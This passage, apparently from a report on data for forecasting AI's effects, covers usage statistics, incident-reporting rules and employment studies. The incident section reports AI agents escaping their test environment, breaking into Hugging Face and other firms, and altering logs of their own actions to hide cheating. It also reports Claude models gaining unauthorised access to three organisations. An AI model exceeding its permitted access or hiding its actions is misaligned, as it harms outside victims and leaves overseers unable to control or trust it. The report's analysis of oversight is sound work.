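Anthropic also compared success with Claude's estimate of how long a person would need for each task. API success fell from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to 45% on tasks of five hours or more, crossing 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, Anthropic extrapolated that success would fall to 50% at about 19 hours. METR's time horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the sample, was about two hours. The figures differ partly because METR sets the tasks, whereas customers choose their own and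 can correct Claude along the way. Anthropic warns that a better model might not raise these success rates, because people may bring harder work. Usage data are therefore a poor substitute for test scores as a measure of capability.

Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the ten most common tasks had fallen to 19% of Claude.ai conversations in February, as coding moved to the API and new casual users asked about sport and home repairs. The share of automation on the API fell sharply. The widely cited 77% automation share therefore describes only August 2025 and should not serve as the starting point for a forecast.

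### Coding agents and the June report

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In Claude Code, Claude edits files and runs programs. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions by Claude.

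The mix of work changed quickly. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to about 20%. Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. Novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level and above. Forecasters could track this gap, because its closing would suggest that models had begun to supply the judgement people now bring.

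The newest edition of the index, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), replaced seven-day samples with continuous daily sampling and began to record what each conversation produced, such as an email or an app. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The median chat that produced a blog post involved 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human instruction.

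Daily data also remove a source of error in the earlier reports, which sampled one week every few months and so could not separate seasonal changes from a trend. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends, and schoolwork follows the academic calendar. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November to 12% in February, partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

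### What OpenAI publishes

ChatGPT has far more users than Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it by July 2025. OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard conducted the study, and OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the study's sample at 1.5 million conversations. Software classified the conversations, as it does for the index. The study found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations.

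The study found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, according to National Review, while computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude.ai conversations in August 2025. The categories don't match exactly, and OpenAI counted messages while Anthropic counted conversations. If ten people each ask for a recipe in one message and an eleventh sends 30 messages about a program in one conversation, programming is 9% of the conversations and 75% of the messages. But most of the gap is probably real, because Claude attracts programmers.

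OpenAI turned its study into a regular series, OpenAI Signals, in February 2026. By late October, *Signals individual data* (2026) covered messages from July 2024 to September 2026, so its newest data were less than four weeks old. Anthropic took eight weeks to publish its November sample and about six to publish its February one. OpenAI also gives the share of messages for each O*NET work activity, which could help put both companies' data on a roughly common scale.

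The two series differ on whether low-use countries are catching up. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026) found that countries with low use per person were gradually gaining on the leaders in the second quarter of 2026. In Anthropic's data, the 20 leading countries increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48% between November and February. Both can be true if ChatGPT is spreading through the general public and Claude through software firms. A forecaster with only one of the series could draw the wrong conclusion about AI as a whole.

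### Sources that cover several providers

To combine the companies' figures, forecasters need to know how much each product is used. If ChatGPT has ten times as many conversations as Claude.ai, and we treat the two programming figures as comparable, the combined programming share is (10 × 4.2 + 36) / 11, or about 7%. If ChatGPT has only three times as many, the share is about 12%. Forecasters can't get the ratio of conversations from either company's report.

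API routing services can supply part of it. OpenRouter, for example, passes developers' requests to models from many companies, so its logs show when customers switch between them. But its customers are developers who like to compare models, and large firms with their own contracts usually buy directly from the provider. When a growing customer leaves a router to buy directly, the router's data show a fall in use even though the customer's use is rising.

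Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards, uses its customers' payments to estimate how many firms pay for AI. Payments are stronger evidence than survey answers that a firm has bought AI, but they don't show what the firm does with it. They also leave out free products and AI built into other software. Price changes make it harder to infer use from spending. If a firm's spending doubles while the price of each unit of text falls by two-thirds, its use has grown sixfold.

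Public code is a third source of evidence. Anthropic cites a finding that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025. This measure covers agents from several companies but excludes private code.

### What usage predicts

Usage data respond quickly to events. On 14 April, the day before the US deadline for tax returns, the share of tax conversations on Claude was eight times its average in May. Anthropic's data on delegation can also show changes before official surveys of firms record them, if they ever do. Between November and February, two kinds of automated API work at least doubled their share: sales outreach, such as drafting emails to strangers, and monitoring financial markets.

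Anthropic calls its measures a "leading indicator" of AI's economic effects. It says the strongest test will be whether they can explain changes in the labour market, and some outside economists have begun to use them for that. One of the index's forecasts has already needed a large revision.

The forecast concerned how soon people in every US state would use Claude equally often. Anthropic measures this with a usage index: a place's share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population. Denmark's score of 2.1 means that its residents use Claude about twice as much as its population would suggest. The model assumes that each state's score moves towards 1 by a constant proportion:

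ln(score now) = β × ln(score three months ago).

The closer β is to 1, the slower the convergence. Closing 90% of the gap takes ln(0.1) / ln(β) quarters. The simplest estimate, from August and November 2025, was β = 0.77, which gives just over two years. But a state whose August score was too high by chance would probably look closer to average in November, so sampling errors alone can look like convergence. Anthropic corrected for this with data on each state's workforce and got a β of 0.86 to 0.89, or about four to five years. It published a range of two to five years in January, then changed it to five to nine years ten weeks later, after one more reading.

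A third observation revealed that this was a model error. Anthropic had warned in January that its estimate rested on three months of data.

Success rates can also change a forecast. Anthropic had earlier estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. Accounting for tasks on which Claude fails reduced the estimate to about 1.0, which lowers AI's total contribution to output per hour over the decade from roughly 20% to 10%.

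Usage records are less helpful for forecasting how much AI will speed up science, because people may use AI most where it is easiest to use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that, in Anthropic's study of 207,049 research sessions, data analysis made up 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions. But Anthropic estimated that researchers spend 27.6% of their time on data analysis, and the scientists in its survey rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

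### Whose use is missing

The Claude.ai sample for January covered the individual plans (Free, Pro and Max) and left out the plans for teams and large organisations. The API sample covers only requests that go directly to Anthropic. OpenAI's data on individuals exclude its business plans and its coding agent, Codex, and OpenAI acknowledges that they probably understate business and technical use. It publishes a separate series on firms. The Claude Code study left out sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and wants to measure next. This may be the most important omission for forecasters, since people delegate most in those sessions.

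Customers' records also leave out models that people run on their own machines, and they contain little about models in use inside the companies that build them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a one-off study published by Anthropic, found that by August, AI agents there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked.

The users in the records are unusual. Anthropic linked the usage records of about 9,700 people to their survey answers. About 30% of them worked in computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American employees, and only 12% were women. Anthropic says the survey does not represent the general population. Chatterji and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's much larger user base brings their data closer to the average chatbot user, which is a good argument for consumer use but a weak one for use by firms.

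### When Claude grades Claude

The index relies on a model to classify each conversation, and the model can make mistakes. If 40% of conversations are really automated, and the model correctly labels 90% of these but mislabels 10% of the others, the reported share will be 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42%. If the true share then rises by ten points and the error rates stay constant, the reported share rises by only eight, so the trend looks smaller but is still visible.

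Changing the classifier causes a larger error. If a new version mislabels 15% of the others, the reported share rises from 42% to 45% even though nobody has changed their behaviour. Anthropic changed classifiers, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, between its August and November samples. It says that such changes have modest effects, so they probably do not explain the whole seven-point fall in directive use. Anthropic could measure the effect of each change by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored sample and publishing both results.

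Its other checks are encouraging but limited. In more than 90% of the Claude Code sessions that the classifier labelled as writing or changing code, automatic logs showed that code had changed. For the January measures, a researcher compared the classifier's answers with human ratings on a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Anthropic concluded that the measures are right in direction but not exact. In an earlier test, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group, but that test covered only topics, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or the user's mood. Two runs on the same data produce different groups, so Anthropic advises against reading much into small differences in group size.

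### Privacy and rare uses

Anthropic publishes a group of similar requests only if it contains at least 500 conversations from 250 accounts. In a sample of one million, a use that makes up less than 0.05% of conversations disappears or merges into a broader group. The threshold protects individuals but hides rare uses, which matter most for forecasting harm.

Anthropic had a team at Imperial College London test the privacy protection on data it planned to release. The team spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which will hide more data. OpenAI also uses minimum group sizes, and adds differential privacy, which mixes small random errors into each figure so that nobody can work backwards to one person's messages. OpenAI (2026) also excludes users who give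 their age as under 18 and those who have opted out of training.

Privacy safeguards also limit what forecasters can learn about change over time. Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study it runs for outside researchers. This makes it harder to identify anyone by comparing studies, but it also prevents researchers from following the same people as they delegate more. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its safeguards before allowing such research.

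### Who decides what to release

Anthropic concedes that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and Anthropic ran their questions through its software. Anthropic could review their work only to protect users' privacy and its own confidential information, to keep out information that would help people break its rules, and to check accuracy. It removed or edited 2–3% of the groups in each study and gave the reasons. In its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, by contrast, METR lost most of the evidence it found most informative.

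The Stanford team found that over half of conversations delegated work that has real consequences for others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people kept such tasks for themselves. METR's early results indicate that newer models save programmers more time. METR also found that Claude's estimates of how long a task would take without AI correlate with real completion times. If that correlation holds up, usage records could provide a running estimate of the speed-up that METR's repeated trial of programmers failed to measure.

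The pilot has limits as a model for wider access. Anthropic chose partners it already knew, kept the final decision on what to share, and included no data from business customers. The researchers could not read any conversations, so they tested their questions on a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic found the work slow and expensive and has not decided how far to expand the pilot.

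Anthropic also chooses the publication schedule. It released editions in January, March and June 2026, but by mid-November it had not updated the index's data page since 26 June, even though it now collects data every day.

The index also reports shares, but forecasting diffusion requires totals. Between December 2024 and August 2025, the share of Claude.ai conversations about business and finance halved, from 6% to 3%, even though their number rose. Total use must therefore have at least doubled, but readers cannot tell whether it grew twofold or tenfold. Anthropic could publish total use each month relative to a starting value of 100, which would show growth without disclosing how many customers it has.

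## Incident reports: public databases and legal duties

Published usage records don't show rare uses, so forecasters learn about harm mainly from incident reports. Public databases collect events that journalists have already covered, while laws in California and the European Union require companies to notify an authority of events that might otherwise stay private.

### What the public databases collect

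A small non-profit organisation runs the AI Incident Database. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Anyone may submit a news story, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to one already listed. The database passed 1,000 incidents in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index, which uses the database's yearly totals, reported 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023.

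The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to scan the news and an AI model to separate incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. This method collects far more events than human editors could, but it makes mistakes that an editor would catch. One example is the OECD's entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). According to its AI-written summary, OpenAI's agents both breached outside companies and never left OpenAI's network. The explanation of its label is based on the assumption that "no direct harm has occurred yet", which would make the case a hazard. A forecaster who counted only incidents would then leave out this entry, although the agents had already entered other companies' systems.

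### What companies must report

California's law on frontier AI is called SB 53. Its text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one event
- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
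- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last kind can apply before anyone is hurt or a billion dollars is lost. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could reveal problems earlier than incident reports, but the law exempts both from public records requests. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but according to CalMatters (2025), the version these recipients get may omit anything a company calls a trade secret.

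The EU has separate reporting duties for two kinds of AI, one of which is general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Developers of these models report to the European Commission's AI Office. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, they must report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines. After the first report, developers send updates every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

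Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission wants this requirement to fit the OECD's common reporting framework, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), which would let forecasters compare official reports with press reports. Forecasters will have to wait, because a law that took effect in July postponed the deadlines for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

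| Arrangement | Who reports | Deadline | Who may read the reports | Reports so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | None | Anyone | More than 1,000 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Software that scans the news | None | Anyone | Many more, with no editor to select them |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; the public may too | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State officials, who may pass them on | First official summary due in 2027 |
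| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of models with systemic risk | 2 days (infrastructure), 5 (cybersecurity), 10 (deaths), 15 (other harm) | The AI Office and national authorities | At least one, from OpenAI |
| EU, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for disrupted infrastructure | National authorities and the Commission | Few likely before the delayed rules begin |

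The deadlines are short, but a forecaster outside government has no right to see any of the reports they produce.

### OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names Modal Labs as a second victim.

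*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the main attack to 8–13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that its systems had been breached, but it did not know by whom. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI staff found evidence that the company's agents were responsible, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

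OpenAI therefore published sooner than either law would have required. Even the EU's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches would have given it until 25 July. The delay came earlier, because the company took 12 days from the start of the main attack to discover its own part in it. Legal deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a shorter one would not have brought the news forward. OpenAI has also acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A duty to report that activity might have given two months' warning.

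Other companies then checked their own records. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for a hearing on 10 August, reports that Anthropic reviewed its past hacking tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar case. Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

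OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the attack, and they published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including the models' reasoning, and arranged conversations with staff. Forlini says the study covered 7–13 July, while Mission Local says it covered 26 June to 13 July. METR described the records as focused on the shorter period, which may explain the difference. Neither period includes May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their analysis therefore describes one attack in detail but gives little basis for estimating how often OpenAI misses such behaviour, which a forecaster of control failures would most like to know.

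### What the regulators asked

At the 10 August hearing, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The briefing paper for the hearing describes the law as covering death, injury and damage above $1 billion, but omits a fourth kind of incident, deception. METR and Redwood found that the agents had altered records of their own actions to hide cheating. The law exempts only tests designed to provoke deception, and this one tested hacking. Whether the case qualified depends on what counts as "materially increased catastrophic risk", and reasonable officials could disagree about that. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

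European lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act required the serious incident report that OpenAI filed with the Commission. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that it may not have. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient. By mid-October it had sent both companies questions about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could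 open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

California's attorney general opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena around the start of October and sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the state alleges that OpenAI officials told it the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

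If the allegation is right, it gives the first rough total of control failures at a leading company. The total came from an investigation rather than a database or a reporting duty. The state judged that the best known of these failures fell below the threshold, so a register of SB 53 reports would probably have contained few or none of them.

### Why raw counts mislead

The number of reported incidents is a product of three quantities:

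reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share reported.

A count can double because any one of the three doubles. In the illustrative table below, the starting year has 100 reported incidents, and each later row shows a different way the count could reach 200.

| What changed | Uses | Incidents per billion uses | Share reported | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1 billion | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
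| More use | 2 billion | 1,000 | 10% | 200 |
| More harm per use | 1 billion | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| More attention | 1 billion | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Much more use, safer products, more attention | 4 billion | 250 | 20% | 200 |

In the last row, the true incident rate per use has fallen by three quarters, but the number of reported incidents has doubled. A forecaster who divided reported incidents by use would see the rate fall only by half, from 100 to 50 per billion uses, because the share of incidents reported has also doubled.

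The AI Index's figures allow a rough version of the same division. Incidents rose by a factor of 1.56 between 2023 and 2024, while ChatGPT's weekly users about tripled, according to OpenAI's announcements. Incidents per user would then have fallen by nearly half. But the database also includes incidents involving driverless cars and facial recognition, which have nothing to do with ChatGPT, so the example mainly shows how much the result depends on the divisor. This is one reason Stein and colleagues want governments to link incident data with usage data. Outsiders can't calculate the rate properly without the companies' usage totals.

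New reporting rules can suddenly change incident counts. In August, OpenAI asked California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If the state also required companies to report those incidents, its count could rise from around zero to dozens with no change in how agents behave. Regulators could keep the counts comparable over time by marking which reports would have counted under the old rule.

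Dates cause a similar problem. Anthropic disclosed its three cases together at the end of July because it had just searched for them. A chart by date of disclosure would show a burst of accidents that month, although Anthropic's cases occurred earlier. Forecasters need the dates of both occurrence and disclosure, and the gap between them also measures how long incidents stay hidden.

### Breach reports and software flaws

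Some incident counts give early warning. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52.

A new rule is unlikely to explain the rise, because Japanese law had required companies to report such breaches since 2022. The number of companies holding personal data cannot have grown eightfold in six months. Greater attention may account for part of the rise, and a single breach at a shared supplier can lead each of its customers to file a report. Even so, an increase this large and sudden probably reflects more attacks. Many of these attacks are thought to involve AI, though breach reports rarely contain proof of which tools the attacker used.

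On 24 November, the British government's cyber agency described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). Japan's running total in mid-October would have given a strong hint of this more than five weeks earlier. The regulator had that total, but a forecaster would have needed it weekly. The British agency also judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that attackers were using cheap open models. The count therefore measured adoption of existing capabilities more than gains in capability.

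Counts of software vulnerabilities are a more ambiguous signal. Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. These figures count discovered flaws, most of which existed before anyone looked for them, so a rise can be good news if maintainers fix the flaws before attackers use them.

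The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, 100,000 flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones, more than double the 2025 figure of fewer than 700. The backlog of repairs may be the better leading indicator. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers, so about 4% were fixed. If flaws are reported faster than they are fixed, attackers will have more known weaknesses to try, and a forecaster could see this months before the break-ins.

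### How aviation collects near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it roughly 100,000 accounts of errors and near misses a year. NASA removes the names and publishes a selection in a searchable public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, pays for the system but cannot use the reports to punish people, except in cases of crime or accident. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty.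 Accidents must be reported separately to the National Transportation Safety Board.

AI has no system for reporting near misses like the one NASA runs for aviation. In the EU, companies must provide data on near misses only when they report a serious incident, which is too late for a warning. With a system like NASA's, other developers might have learned of the activity OpenAI detected in May, and Anthropic might have searched its records before July.

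Stein and colleagues argue that a reporting system needs a clear aim, usually either learning or accountability. In aviation, separate bodies pursue these aims, while the EU's AI Office both receives incident reports and can fine the companies that send them. The Commission says that filing a report does not admit wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. OpenAI's experience will not encourage other companies to report. It disclosed the attack within a day of finding out, filed a report that it may not have been required to file, and now faces a lawsuit and perhaps a fine.

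The argument for accountability is that voluntary disclosure left out the figure of 80. Anonymity would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. An anonymous report about one of the thousands of flights in a day is hard to trace, but only a few companies build the strongest models, and engineers at one could often guess which rival a report described. Reports from individual employees, protected as pilots are, would avoid some of these problems. SB 53 already protects whistleblowers at the largest developers, but it covers serious risks, not everyday errors.

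Even in aviation, forecasters can't calculate error rates from voluntary reports, because nobody knows what share of errors pilots report. NASA warns users of its database about this. Forecasters instead take the number of accidents from compulsory reports and divide it by hours flown. A good system does not guarantee safety by itself. Stein and colleagues note that investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

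### Forecasting from incidents

Incident data are most useful for forecasting incidents like those already reported. Last month's breaches are a reasonable guide to next month's because attackers who find an easy method keep using it until defenders adapt.

Control failures can be forecast in a similar way if companies count all of them. Suppose a company has 80 episodes in a year in which agents escape control, and one of them ends in a break-in as serious as Hugging Face's. If it runs three times as many agents the next year and nothing else changes, it should expect 240 episodes and three serious break-ins. If they occur independently, the chance of at least one is

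1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95%.

If better containment cuts the rate by nine-tenths, the expected number falls to 0.3 and the chance of at least one falls to 26%. The forecast depends far more on how well the safeguards work than on how many agents the company runs, so the most valuable data would be a regular count of minor escapes before and after each improvement. Assuming independence is generous, because about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face together. Past counts also don't help forecast kinds of failure that have never happened, which include most of the catastrophes SB 53 is meant to prevent.

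Incident reports are a poor guide to how fast AI capabilities are improving. People can report an incident only after a model has caused harm and someone has noticed, and good tests find the same ability sooner. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws that had survived for decades. The announcement came months before the full surge in recorded vulnerabilities. The number of incidents can also fall while models improve, if safeguards improve faster.

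Incidents occasionally reveal something about unreleased models. OpenAI blamed the July attack on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released, KQED reported that week. Outsiders learned from this that the stronger model existed and could take part in a real break-in. But OpenAI had been testing both models without the safeguards used in its public products. With those safeguards, the same model might have caused no incident, in which case the public would have had no sign of what it could do.

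## Employment data: payroll records and official surveys

When an employer decides not to fill a job, there is no dated event for anyone to report and no identifiable victim to report it. Economists therefore look for AI's effect on employment indirectly, by checking whether the jobs AI could do are shrinking relative to other jobs.

### Scoring occupations by exposure

An occupation's exposure is an estimate of how much of its work AI could do or speed up. The most widely used scores come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who published them in 2024. They asked people and GPT-4 to judge, for each task in the O*NET database, whether a language model could halve the time it takes without loss of quality. A task counts in full if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software:

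exposure = (tasks exposed directly + 0.5 × tasks exposed with extra software) / all tasks.

If a model alone could speed up six of an occupation's 20 tasks, and a model with extra software could speed up another eight, each of those eight counts half and the score is (6 + 4) / 20 = 0.5. Researchers then rank occupations by score and usually split them into five groups. Bank tellers, bookkeepers and receptionists score high, and construction workers score low.

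Researchers then compare employment in exposed and other jobs over time, often within the same firm or age group. Suppose a firm's young staff fall from 100 to 80 in exposed jobs and from 100 to 90 in other jobs. Some of the loss in exposed jobs reflects the firm shrinking, so researchers compare the 80 with the 90 and find that exposed employment is 11% lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs. They assume that employment in both groups would have changed at the same rate without AI, and most disputes about the results concern this assumption.

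Exposure scores also describe what AI could do, but employers may not be using it for those tasks. Some researchers therefore rank occupations by how often people use AI for the tasks involved, based on usage records such as Anthropic's.

### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms that employ over 26 million Americans. It follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

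The data show no general loss of jobs. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but did not lose or dismiss more of them, and base pay hardly changed.

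The study's three headline figures, 13%, 16% and 19%, do not form a series because the last was measured differently. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* first reported 13% in August 2025, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported 16% that November, both from a regression that removes changes affecting a whole firm. The 19% is a simple comparison without that adjustment. By the simple measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points in 11 months. A forecaster who drew a line through the three headline figures would overstate that rate by about half.

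*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that its firm-adjusted estimates became more sensitive to choices of method after improvements in data processing. The estimates still point to a decline, but are less precise.

The other checks compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, among firms with records since 2018, and then adjust for other differences between occupations that might explain the gap.

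| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, from 18 points to 9. Whether to adjust depends on why graduates' jobs suffered. If the pandemic damaged young people's schooling, the adjustment removes an effect that AI didn't cause. But if AI replaces the textbook knowledge that degrees certify, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

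Excluding technology firms and computer occupations changes the results little. The decline is steepest in the states where people use Claude most, and in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI. An occupation one standard deviation higher on that measure of automation had about 10% lower employment growth among the youngest workers. Occupations where people use AI mainly to help with their own work show no such decline. This pattern is harder to explain by interest rates or remote work, but the researchers stress that their results do not prove AI was the cause.

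### Smaller effects in other countries

French data show a similar fall in hiring without a clear fall in jobs. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, a note from France's central bank, that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Departures have fallen too, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. In press reports of the hiring figures, Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) puts the fall in junior hiring in office jobs at 28%, and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

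A large fall in hiring can have little effect on headcount. Suppose an employer with 100 young staff normally hires 30 and loses 30 a year. If hiring drops by 28%, to about 22, and departures drop to 25, headcount falls by only 3% in the first year. Hiring therefore shows a change earlier than headcount does, but a year of weak hiring may also reflect people staying in their jobs because they see few openings elsewhere.

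Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The office's November 2026 study of youth hiring found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Young Canadians are finding it harder to get work, but hiring has also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

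Swedish researchers had the best data, official registers covering the entire workforce. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* reports that by June 2025 employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 6.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employer. The researchers attribute the general fall in Swedish job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

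| Country | Data | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| United States | ADP payroll records | Young workers' employment in exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers by June 2026 |
| Sweden | Registers of all workers | 6.5% relative decline within the same employer by June 2025 |
| France | Hires, departures and firms' headcount | Permanent hires fell more in exposed jobs; no clear difference in headcount at heavy users of AI |
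| Canada | Official employment and hiring data | Employment grew at all levels of exposure; little evidence that AI explains weak youth hiring |

### Why the results differ

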